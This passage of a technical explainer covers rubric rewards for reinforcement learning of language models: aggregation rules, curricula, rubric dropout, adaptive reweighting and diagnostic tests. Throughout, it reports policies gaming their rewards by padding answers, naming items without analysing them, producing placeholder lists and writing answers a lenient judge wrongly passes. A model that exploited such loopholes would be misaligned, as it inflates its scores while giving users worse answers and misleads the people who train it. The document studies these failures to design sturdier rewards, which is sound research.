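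Language models produced all these scores. On HealthBench's physician labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an agreement score of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. With two other judges, the sum still lowered appropriateness and the other rules still recovered part of the loss, but the size of the loss varied. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8 with Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge. GPT-5.6-luna also ranked the groups with original wording slightly above ProRubric, so the small differences between the better rules are not reliable.

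Research on evaluation gives some reason to doubt that the method of aggregation matters much. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and found that neither new weights nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved the scoring of responses. The failure of new weights in the medical experiment agrees with this result. But *From Structure to Validity* did not train a policy on the scores, and two aggregation rules that rank ordinary answers almost alike can still differ on the unusual answers that emerge in training.

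### Why one overall score did well

The overall score worked surprisingly well, given the dilution theorem of Motwani and colleagues. The theorem implies that one verdict on 30 equally weighted criteria carries only about 1/900 as much information about each criterion as a separate verdict on it would. But adding up scores for the individual criteria also dilutes each one, so neither rule gave the policy a clean signal about any single criterion.

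The theorem also assumes that the judge combines the criteria with fixed weights. A judge may instead treat a missed emergency as decisive and mark the whole answer down, much as a joint group would. Even under the theorem's formula, a criterion with half the total weight would keep a quarter of its information, not 1/900. The dilution would fall on minor criteria, where it does less harm.

Dilution and compensation also affect training differently. Dilution makes each verdict a noisy measure of any one criterion, but a 300-step run averages that noise over 153,600 scored responses. Compensation biases every batch towards points that are easy to earn, so more data doesn't remove the bias.

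The judge's overall score can also penalise faults that the rubric leaves out, which no way of adding up the criteria could do. When the researchers inserted an unnecessary high-risk test into existing answers, the overall score fell, although the rubrics did not forbid such tests.

More accurate verdicts on individual criteria are an unlikely explanation. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges that had to give reasons were less accurate when they assessed one criterion per call than when they assessed all the criteria together, by 3.0 points on macro-F1. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges that can read images, finds that assessing the criteria together generally makes judges less sensitive to tradeoffs between them. In the medical experiment, however, the judge read the whole checklist at once under both rules, and the only difference was whether it returned a verdict on each criterion or a single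 number.

An overall score doesn't show the designer which criteria the policy is failing, and it relies on the judge to decide how much each criterion counts.

### Missing criteria or the wrong sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues suggested that a similar decline in their medical model came from faults the rubrics didn't cover. The ProRubric paper attributes much of the loss in its own experiment to adding the scores together, since the researchers could reduce that loss without changing the criteria.

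A missing criterion can explain why a policy adds padding or false claims, since the reward doesn't penalise them. It cannot explain why a policy neglects a decision that the rubric does mention. Compensation can explain that neglect, because high scores on other criteria can offset a low score on that one. However, no way of combining verdicts can penalise a fault that the judge never considers.

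One experiment allows a rough comparison of their sizes. The researchers added a single criterion to every medical rubric. It required the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

| Reward | Appropriateness without the new criterion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

When the criteria were summed, adding the missing one recovered 8.2 points, about as much as grouping the original criteria. Using ProRubric and the new criterion together recovered 17.1 points, close to the 19.0-point total of their separate gains. The two changes therefore seem to correct largely different problems.

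The new criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so its gain may overstate what a designer could achieve without knowing the test. The researchers left it out of ProRubric for this reason. It was also hard to judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated 52% of the rejections unwarranted in a sample of the untrained model's answers that the training judge had rejected on this criterion. ProRubric's results don't isolate the effect of aggregation either, because the failure clauses add content. The groups with original wording give the cleanest evidence for compensation, and they account for about a third of the loss.

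Even with both changes, 11 points of the loss remained. Some of this probably comes from the sum across groups, which still rewards longer answers that complete more groups. Lenient judging may explain another part. On 27.5% of the physicians' positive criteria, Doubao-lite passed the untrained model's answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not. After training on the sum, this share rose to between 44% and 46%. The policy may have learned to write answers that this family of judges passes too easily, which neither better coverage nor a better aggregation rule would fully fix.

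### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers also trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing. To compare subjects, they scored 200 responses in each on four general criteria: whether the response addresses the main request first, fits the user's context, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the changes from the untrained model, averaged over three runs.

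| Subject | Untrained score | Change with a sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Summing the criteria therefore doesn't always lower appropriateness. The researchers do not know why writing improved, but suggest that a writing policy may work extra material into the text instead of appending it. In medicine, a policy can earn points by naming things without analysing them, while the science criteria require real steps, such as deriving a threshold energy. The science policy earned its points with correct material, but added more of it than the user needed.

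In science, changing only the aggregation did little. Scoring the original criteria in joint groups, or giving the original list one overall score, recovered between 0.5 and 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Rewriting the criteria one by one and then adding up their scores recovered only about 2 points. The improvement seems to have needed both new wording and grouping. The science rubrics were also shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria compared with 27 to 32 in the other subjects, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's shape.

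It is unclear whether the science answers became worse. Most of the fall came from the criterion about unhelpful or repeated material. When judges compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the policy trained on the sum in 262 of 300 pairs. GPT-5.6-luna, however, preferred the untrained model in 151 pairs and the trained one in 15. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained policy more often than the untrained model. Medicine is the clearest case of harm because it is the only subject where both judges preferred the untrained model.

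Joint groups can also lower scores when breadth is the goal. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully an answer covers a scholarly question, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 62.9 with the sum and 61.1 with ProRubric, where its answers sometimes left out less common methods. Across seven benchmarks in the four subjects, however, ProRubric averaged 46.9 and the sum 45.6.

### When one criterion depends on another

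Sometimes one criterion makes sense only if another is met, but not the other way round. For example, a doctor's conclusion that low potassium is unlikely to be causing a patient's symptoms deserves credit only if the doctor also recognises that the patient's potassium level is normal. Recognising the normal level is useful even without the conclusion. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GEAR that handles such one-way links.

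Before training, a language model reads each question and its rubric and marks which criteria depend on which. The links form a graph, and the reward function works through it from the prerequisites to the criteria that depend on them. If a criterion has one prerequisite, its adjusted score is

p × (q + (1 − q)λ)

Here p is the judge's score for the criterion, q is the prerequisite's adjusted score, and λ is the share of credit that remains when the prerequisite fails. A criterion with several prerequisites has one such factor for each. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 when the prerequisite determines whether the criterion applies.

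Suppose the judge scores the conclusion about potassium 0.9 but scores recognising the normal level only 0.1. A sum would count the conclusion at 0.9, a strong link would count it at 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25, and a hard gate would count it at 0.

Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on medical, writing and legal tasks, changing only how the criteria were combined into one reward. The table gives each model's average score on the three tasks, over three runs. In one version, the researchers wrote the links between criteria into the wording of the dependent criteria and then used an ordinary sum.

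| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Links in the wording, then a sum | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Rewording the criteria without using a graph captured about half of the gain. The links had to be meaningful. When the same number of links were placed at random, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.6, slightly below its score with the sum. Stronger suppression than the default also lowered the scores. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR's response in 73% of the pairs where they had a preference.

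The hard gate probably did poorly while joint groups succeeded because the two methods handle the judge's mistakes differently. Under a hard gate, one mistaken rejection of a prerequisite also cancels the credit for every criterion that depends on it. Multiplying separate verdicts would also compound mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejected a met criterion 10% of the time, a response that met all eight criteria in a group would pass only 43% of the time. ProRubric avoids this by asking the judge for one verdict on the whole group.

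GEAR's tests used new prompts but the same kinds of criteria as its training, so they resemble the coverage measure more than the appropriateness measure. They do not show whether GEAR would prevent the loss measured with physicians' held-out criteria in the ProRubric experiment. Human reviewers judged 92% of a sample of GEAR's links valid but did not count the links the model had missed.

The links can also switch off a penalty that should apply. In one example GEAR gives its annotating model, the penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy applies only if the answer mentions that the patient is pregnant. An answer that overlooked the pregnancy and recommended the drug would escape the penalty. Such a penalty should depend on the facts in the prompt, not on what the answer mentions.

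### Which criteria to join

The revised rubric for the bicarbonate question in the previous section shows how a designer might choose among these rules. An answer that calculates the full requirement but recommends no dose earns 0.7 points for the calculation and 0.9 for not recommending the dangerous full dose, a total of 1.6 out of 3.3, or 0.48. If recommending the right dose and avoiding the full dose form a joint group, the same answer earns only 0.21.

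The group should not include the explanation of why the first dose is partial. If it did, the reward for an answer with the right dose and the calculation but no explanation would fall from 0.79 to 0.21, the same as for the answer that recommends the dangerous dose. A patient is better off with the right dose, even unexplained. Criteria belong in a joint group only if meeting some of them is worth little without the others. The explanation suits a one-way link instead, since it has little value when the dose is wrong.

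A designer who considers the dose essential can use a stricter rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two or more, and otherwise uses the weighted sum. A response with the wrong dose would then earn nothing, however good its calculation or explanation. But, as with any strict gate, a policy that never found the right dose would learn nothing from the question.

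## Changing the criteria or their weights during training

A reward with well-chosen criteria and a sound aggregation rule can still stop providing a useful training signal before training ends. As the policy improves, its responses all get the same score on more of the criteria. With more training, the policy may also learn to produce responses that the judge wrongly passes. To keep a rubric useful for longer, researchers have tried adding its criteria one at a time, hiding a random part of it at each step, and giving more weight to the criteria on which the current responses differ.

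### Why a fixed reward stops teaching

A criterion is saturated when every response in a group meets it. Saturated criteria have no effect on the advantages, and neither do criteria that no response meets. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, measured how common both cases are before training by sampling groups of responses from two models to 1,300 prompts, some from HealthBench and some about images. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were saturated, and no response met another 20% to 33%. About half of the criteria with the highest weights were either saturated or met by no response. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that between 52% and 81% of criteria had the same verdict for every response in a group, depending on the model and dataset.

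Motwani and colleagues derive a formula that separates the ways in which learning can stop. It applies when the reward for a response is the probability that the judge prefers it to another response from the same policy. An idealised update with a small step size η then raises the average quality of the responses by about

½ × η × D × S

D is the average difference in quality between two responses. S is the judge's chance of picking the better response, minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If two responses typically differ by 0.2 and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, D × S is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Learning stops when D is zero because the responses are equally good, or when S is zero because the judge can no longer tell which is better. If the policy finds responses that exploit the judge's errors, S can become negative, and further training then lowers quality.

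Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed such a decline. They trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy's answers to 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. Between steps 400 and 600, the policy earned 98% of the available reward on its training prompts, so better answers could hardly raise its reward.

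### Adding criteria one at a time

Motwani and colleagues tested how long a single criterion stays useful by training separate copies of Qwen3-4B to write fiction, each on one criterion, such as plot coherence. The stories improved on that criterion for all 200 steps, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. The full method, Rubric Curriculum RL, therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps.

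At each step the policy writes eight responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model compares them in pairs on each criterion introduced so far. A response's score on a criterion is the share of the other seven responses that it beats. The newest criterion has half the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. The 13 fiction criteria start with following the prompt and end with originality. In the last 100 of the 1,300 steps, originality has a weight of 1/2 and each older criterion has 1/24. The method still dilutes the older criteria, but only after the policy has had time to learn them.

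Pairwise scoring also prevents saturation in the usual sense, because the average score in a group is always one half, so the responses can't all earn full marks. But the judge must pick a winner even when two responses are equally good. If it chose at random in every pair, the scores of the eight responses would still have a standard deviation of about 0.19, and the update would be based on noise.

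### Separating the curriculum from the comparisons

Rubric Curriculum RL changes both when the criteria apply and how the judge scores them. The table separates the two changes, showing how often GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's stories over those of the untrained Qwen3-4B on the FictionBench benchmark.

| Scoring method | All criteria from the start | Criteria added one at a time |
|---|---|---|
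| A score for each response | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Pairwise comparison | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain came from pairwise comparison. With ordinary scores, the curriculum did not help, but with comparisons it added 4.3 points to the win rate. Each win rate is based on 40 pairs of stories, which GPT-5.2 judged seven times each, so its standard error could be as large as seven points. On a second benchmark, Creative Writing V3, the curriculum raised the win rate by 0.3 points with ordinary scores and 1.1 with comparisons.

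The order of the criteria did not seem to matter either. Motwani and colleagues arranged them from basic storytelling to style, but three random orders had FictionBench win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. Giving all the active criteria equal weight, instead of giving half the weight to the newest, lowered the win rate only to 72.1%.

The evidence that the curriculum kept the writing varied is better. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next words. Under the full method, entropy ended at 93% of its starting value. With pairwise comparison alone it fell to 83% within 300 steps, and with a fixed rubric and ordinary scores it ended at 73%. Varied responses give the judge more differences to reward, which may explain why the full method was still improving after 1,000 steps.

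Three professional annotators preferred stories from the full method to stories from the untrained model 70.5% of the time. This supports the claim that the stories improved, but it is not separate evidence that the curriculum helped, because the annotators did not compare them with stories from a model trained on a fixed rubric.

In medicine, the curriculum seems to have mattered more. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with 13 general criteria, adding one every 50 steps. The table gives the improvement over the untrained model on HealthBench and on its consensus subset, whose criteria several physicians had validated.

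| Training reward | HealthBench | Consensus subset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed general rubric | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Fixed rubrics specific to each prompt | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Curriculum with ordinary scores | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Curriculum with pairwise comparison | 14.6% | 25.4% |

Motwani and colleagues suggest that comparisons added little here because health criteria are easier to check, so ordinary scores are already reliable. The fixed-rubric baseline may also have been weak because its judge gave one score for the whole rubric, which by the criterion dilution theorem carries little information about any single criterion. Scoring all 13 criteria separately from the start would show how much of the gain came from adding them gradually.

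### Hiding some criteria at each step

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats a rubric as one estimate of what a good response requires, and reward hacking as overfitting to that estimate. Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, varies the estimate by leaving a random share f of a prompt's criteria out of the weighted sum at each training step, always keeping at least three. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is left out.

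The same criteria must be hidden for all responses to the same prompt. Otherwise, one response might score higher than another only because it was graded on easier criteria.

The running example has too few components for the real method, but it shows the effect of hiding one. The table gives the GRPO advantages when the program hides each of the three components in turn, and their average over the three cases.

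| Response | Length hidden | Format hidden | Correctness hidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.50 | +0.50 | −1.22 | −0.07 |
| B | +0.50 | −1.50 | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| C | +0.50 | +0.50 | +1.22 | +0.74 |
| D | −1.50 | +0.50 | 0.00 | −0.33 |

Response A, the only correct one, now averages −0.07, up from −0.50 under the full sum. But training still favours C, the tidy wrong answer. Random hiding treats all components alike, so it can't prioritise one if the weights don't already do so.

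Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, hiding criteria shrinks every response's average lead or deficit by the same factor, 1 − f. What differs between responses is the noise. Let δₖ be a response's distance from the group mean on criterion k, and wₖ the criterion's weight. If the program hides each criterion independently with probability f, the variance of the response's total distance from the mean is

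f(1 − f) × [(w₁δ₁)² + … + (w_Kδ_K)²]

Suppose f is one half and two responses each score one point above the mean. The first gains the whole point on a single criterion, while the second gains 0.1 on each of ten. The average lead is 0.5 for both, but its standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Broad improvements therefore produce steadier updates than tricks aimed at one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim that it explains their results.

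### What dropout gained

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science prompts. They tested the medical models on the difficult HealthBench prompts and the science models on 368 ResearchQA prompts that were not in the training data. The table shows the average score from the stronger judge between steps 400 and 600.

| Subject and model size | No dropout | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
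|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. The benefit remained in longer 8-billion-parameter runs that made two full passes through the training data.

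The gains were mostly on criteria that require substance. At step 600, the medical model met 44.0% of the context-awareness criteria when half the criteria were hidden during training, compared with 31.3% when none were, but hiding criteria barely changed its results on communication. When no criteria were hidden, answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer from that stage ran to the length limit.

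Most of these figures come from one run each, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria hidden. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The gains in medicine are therefore uncertain, while the largest gains in science are more than twice the 3.1-point difference between these two runs. The best share of criteria to hide is also uncertain. In a wider test on the 8-billion-parameter medical model, hiding 20% to 50% gave scores between 28.5 and 30.1, and hiding 60% gave 27.7, slightly below the run without dropout.

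One of Motwani and colleagues' baselines for fiction used a form of dropout that randomly hid criteria. This raised the FictionBench win rate from 57.5% to 65.7%, still below the 69.6% for pairwise comparison with a fixed rubric. On Creative Writing V3, it lowered the win rate from 61.1% to 55.4%.

### Hiding overlapping criteria together

If several criteria reward the same thing, hiding one of them has little effect. Suppose three criteria all require a clear final answer, and the program hides each independently with probability one half. All three are hidden one time in eight, so the policy still gets some reward for a clear final answer the other seven times. If the program instead hides or keeps all three together, the requirement disappears half the time.

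Criteria in a rubric often overlap. When Yang and colleagues hid a random half of the criteria in science rubrics, the variance in the reward within a group fell by only about 20%. Before training, they then used a model that converts text into vectors to cluster criteria with similar wording, and they hid each cluster as a unit. For example, one cluster in a probability question contains the criteria for using the right formula, simplifying the fraction and giving the answer 1/2.

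When about half of the rubric was hidden, hiding criteria in whole blocks rather than separately raised the scores given by the stronger judge by 1.5 to 2.2 points in science and 0.8 to 2.8 points in medicine. It also reduced the share of criteria that the training judge passed and the stronger judge rejected. The 2.8-point gain was for the medical model with two runs per method, and the earlier pair of runs gave the opposite result, with 25.1 for blocks and 26.2 for separate criteria.

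### Shifting weight to criteria that separate responses

A designer can also keep every criterion in the reward but change the weights. Constraint multipliers adjust the weights to reach a level the designer has set. POW3R, the method of Tyagi and colleagues, instead gives more weight to criteria on which the policy's responses differ.

Each criterion starts with a factor of 1, which multiplies its human-assigned weight. After the judge has scored a group of responses, the program calculates the standard deviation of the verdicts on each criterion. It divides this by the weighted average for the criterion's category, such as accuracy or style, to get a ratio ρ. It then sets a target and moves the factor a fifth of the way towards it:

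target = ½ + ½ρ, limited to between 0.67 and 1.5

new factor = 0.8 × old factor + 0.2 × target

The new factor applies the next time the prompt comes up. Every category keeps an equal share of the total weight, so a category with many criteria doesn't dominate.

The table gives HealthBench scores for models trained with fixed weights, with fixed weights and equal categories, and with POW3R. Each trained model's score is an average over three runs.

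| Model | Before training | Fixed weights | Equal categories | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

Tyagi and colleagues also trained three models on questions about images. Averaged over all six models, giving the categories equal weight added 1.0 point to the score, and changing the weights during training added another 1.2. Nearly half of the 2.2-point improvement over ordinary fixed weights therefore came from equal weighting, which a designer can set once before training.

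POW3R also reportedly reached the same scores in fewer steps. On the image questions, a 4-billion-parameter model passed 46% by step 83, while the version with equal categories took until step 332. The published settings make this early lead hard to explain. They imply at most 32 prompts per step, so by step 83 the model would have seen about a third of the 8,000 training prompts. Few if any would have come up twice, so nearly all the factors would still be 1 and the two rewards would be almost identical. Either the published description is incomplete or the early lead has another cause.

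Reweighting also made the rewards within a group 25% to 37% more spread out. GRPO cancels any uniform increase in spread, so reweighting can help only by changing the balance among criteria on which the responses already differ.

### When weight follows what is learnable

POW3R lowers the influence of a rare success, whereas GDPO raises it. If the three components in the running example were criteria in one category, the target factor would be 0.95 for correctness, which one response in four meets, and 1.02 each for format and length. Once the factors reached these values, response A's advantage would fall from −0.50 to −0.59, while those of B and D would rise to −0.45. If one response in 16 were correct and half still met each of the other two criteria, the target would be 0.79 for correctness and 1.10 for each of the others.

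The weight therefore moves away from a difficult goal when the policy has just begun to reach it. The limits on the factors restrict this shift. Within a category, one criterion's weight can increase by a factor of at most about 2.2 relative to another's, so a criterion that starts with three times the weight of another always keeps the larger weight. But if a designer gives correctness and layout similar weights, layout could end up with more weight than correctness.

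Verdicts can also vary because the judge is unreliable. If a judge marks a vague criterion as met at random half the time, that criterion has the largest possible variance and gains weight, although the policy can learn nothing from it. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent bias in the judge would also affect the weights.

Other researchers have had mixed results when testing such methods. Yang and colleagues trained a medical model with POW3R, and the stronger judge scored it at 27.0 late in training, compared with 28.2 for fixed weights. The POW3R model also had the highest share of wrongly credited criteria. The researchers suggest that POW3R put more weight on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit. However, they did only one training run, using a modified version of POW3R without categories or gradual changes to the factors.

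Yazdani and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3.5-4B, with one run each. Averaged over four datasets, the policy earned 73.8% of the available points with fixed weights, 74.7% with POW3R and 73.1% with DIVA, which weights each criterion by the variance of its scores. The tests used rubrics like those used in training, so they could miss the kind of decline Yang's group found.

Their own method, Rubric Response Theory, reached 75.5%. It treats a rubric like an exam in which questions differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. The probability that a response of quality z meets a criterion is

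P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b is the criterion's difficulty, and a is how sharply it separates responses. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion, and training updates it as the policy changes. The reward is an estimate of z from the full pattern of verdicts. On two other models, the method met about as many criteria as fixed weights did.

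This approach assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality. A criterion that varies independently of the others, such as dose safety in a rubric mostly about clarity, would have a low value of a and hardly affect the reward. The designer would have to keep it as a separate component.

### Costs, and when to keep the reward fixed

Pairwise scoring requires the most computation of these changes. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 comparisons per prompt, while scoring each response separately on each criterion would take 104 judgments. Sixteen responses would require 1,560 comparisons. Motwani and colleagues limited the computation by using the small starting model as the judge, and suggest that a tournament could rank the responses with fewer comparisons.

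Rubric Dropout adds no work for the judge, which still scores the whole rubric in one call, because the program changes only the sum. POW3R needs a separate verdict on each criterion and several passes through the same prompts before its factors move far from 1. Rubric Response Theory can reduce the amount of judging by choosing which criteria to judge. When it judged half of them, its average score was within 0.1 points of the score with fixed weights and full judging. On medical and science prompts, each training step took 24% to 29% less time than when the method used the full rubric.

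A fixed reward is often enough if the designer can stop training at the right time. In the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, the best checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter model scored 31.2 with the fixed reward and 31.5 with dropout hiding half the criteria. In science, the gap was larger, at 67.5 and 69.8. Finding the best checkpoint takes a stronger judge, which cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge but had to score only occasional samples.

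Fixed rewards also suit components that a program can check exactly. If every response passes a reliable test, the policy has learned what the test requires, and the designer can move on to harder prompts.

Safety penalties should stay in the reward throughout training. If a penalty were hidden half the time, harmful responses would go unpenalised in half the updates, and if a curriculum added it last, the policy could learn the harmful behaviour first. Yang and colleagues propose a separate dropout rate for each criterion, set to zero for those that must always count, but they have not tested it.

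## Testing whether each component still guides behaviour

A reward component can lose its influence during training even if its weight never changes. A designer can check for this with the tests below. The first tests need only logged scores, later ones use edited responses or an agent's predictions of future reward, and the last ones need new training runs or independent judges.

### Log each component's mean and spread

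The training program should record each component's average score and its standard deviation within each group of responses. The average shows whether the policy is improving on that component, and the standard deviation shows whether the policy can still learn from it. An average format score of 0.5 can mean that half the responses in every group have the right format. It can also mean that all the responses have the right format on half the prompts and none do on the rest. The format score can affect GRPO's updates only in the first case, because a reward that is constant within a group drops out of the advantages, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves.

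Another useful number is the share of correct responses that receive a negative advantage, as response A does in the running example.

The log should record what reached the update, which may differ from what the designer intended. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) audited several systems that learned the board game Connect Four. A language model had scored moves in advance, and the program looked up those scores during training. The lookup found a match only 34% of the time in one system and 43% in another, so most moves received no extra reward. Some stored scores were also wrong, with 556 of 3,444 avoidable mistakes given a positive score.

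One of the systems, which learned by imitating a teacher's moves, also had an update rule that differed from its documentation. The documentation implied that a bad result would make the imitated move less likely. But in one batch with an advantage of −1.70, the weight inferred from the logs was +0.25, so training still made the teacher's moves more likely.

A component can vary widely within groups and still have little influence because other components outweigh it. The variation may also come from a judge's random errors, which the designer can estimate by having the judge score the same responses twice.

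### Correlate each component with the advantage

To find out whether a component is outweighed, the designer can correlate its scores with the advantages left after all normalisation, gates and penalties, using several hundred groups. The designer should first subtract each group's average from the component's scores. Otherwise, differences between easy and hard prompts increase the variance of those scores and make the correlation look weaker than it is.

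The table gives the correlations for the four responses in the running example.

| Reward | Correctness | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −0.33 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Each component normalised first | −0.19 | +0.51 | +0.51 |
| Correctness weight of 3 | +0.87 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Gate on correctness | +1.00 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Separate normalisation barely helps correctness here, while the larger weight and the gate both make it dominant. In both of those cases, format and length have negative correlations because the only correct response fails both checks. In a group whose correct responses passed both checks, the gate would favour passing them. A single group can mislead, so the designer should look at the average over many groups.

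Ichihara and colleagues simulate a clearer case, with two independent rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5. Their formula gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.20 for the first reward and 0.98 for the second.

When components overlap, the designer should log their covariances as well as their correlations. Hu and colleagues show that a change in a weak correlation involving a large-scale reward can affect GRPO's advantage more than the same change in a strong correlation between two small-scale rewards.

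A component can correlate positively with the advantage even if the reward doesn't favour it, because it may only accompany another component that the reward does favour. For example, early in training on GSM8K with WAS-PO, the whitening method that eliminated the answer format, format had a negative net weight, yet its correlation with the advantage would have been about +0.83. A linear regression of the advantage on all the components together would reveal the negative weight. The regression becomes unreliable when two components are nearly identical, because few responses in the data then do well on one and badly on the other.

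### Edit responses before training

Logs cover only behaviour that the policy already produces. A designer can find out how the reward would treat other behaviour by editing existing responses and scoring them again, which requires no training.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports such a test on the untrained Qwen3-4B's answers to 300 clinical cases. The researchers made one kind of change at a time and recorded the average change in reward on a 100-point scale. The table compares the weighted sum with three of the other aggregation rules described earlier.

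| Edit | Weighted sum | Joint groups, original wording | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Meet part of a criterion | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +3.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
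| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase is a control because it changes the wording but not the meaning. It moved the score by about one point, and by that standard the weighted sum hardly registered the loss of the key advice. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops this advice and names one more item gains about 6 points. The weakness that later lowered the medical policy's appropriateness was therefore visible in the reward before any training.

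The test also showed weaknesses in ProRubric, which gave more credit than the sum for meeting part of a criterion and took away only 2.2 points for deleting the key advice.

The researchers repeated two of the edits in other subjects. On average, naming an item raised the reward by 2.4 points in dialogue and 1.3 in writing but lowered it by 0.8 in science, where 195 of the 300 edits left it unchanged. Adding correct material that nobody had asked for raised the reward much more, by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science.

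These results don't fully predict what training will do. Adding extra material raised the writing reward almost as much as the medical one, but training on the writing reward made the writing more appropriate. The researchers also modelled their edits on the habits of trained policies, so a designer with no trained policy to study has to guess which habits to test.

For a short rubric, the designer can do a first version of the test on paper. Under the original bicarbonate rubric, deleting the recommended dose from the partial-dose answer but keeping the explanation lowers its reward by 0.19. Adding the formula's calculation raises the reward by 0.19, so the two changes cancel. Under the revised rubric, deleting the dose lowers the reward by 0.30, and adding the calculation raises it by only 0.21.

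### Measure influence with separate value functions

MacGlashan and colleagues measure influence in agents that learn a Q-function, a prediction of future reward for each possible action. Their method, SAC-D, adapts soft actor-critic, an algorithm for tasks with continuous actions such as setting an engine's power. SAC-D learns a separate Q-function for each component and uses their weighted sum to guide the policy.

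The influence of component i in a given situation is

Iᵢ = λ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖

Here Q is the total prediction, Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, ∇ is the slope with respect to the action, and λ is a step size. The formula measures how much one improvement step would change without the component. Because Q is a weighted sum, the influence equals λ × |wᵢ| × ‖∇Qᵢ‖, where wᵢ is the component's weight and ‖∇Qᵢ‖ is the steepness of its own prediction. A component's share is its influence divided by the sum of all the influences.

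In Lunar Lander, the crash penalty had a large share of the influence early in training and a smaller share later. The landing reward had almost no influence at first. The terms for position, angle and velocity kept large shares throughout, which MacGlashan and colleagues interpret as a possible overreliance on these aids to learning. Several other components never had much influence, so a designer might remove them or raise their weights.

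The separate predictions also revealed a fault outside the reward. The simulator gives the landing reward only after the craft has been still for many steps, and the agent's observations don't change during this wait. Because the observations didn't show how soon the reward would arrive, the agent's prediction for landing stayed flat. The prediction improved after the researchers added a measure of how long the craft had been still.

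In another task, a two-legged robot had to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling dominated the reward for moving forward, and the robot often stood still. The researchers lowered the penalty's weight to 0.01, then gradually raised it to 1. Over ten trials, the robot made more forward progress early in training than with a constant weight.

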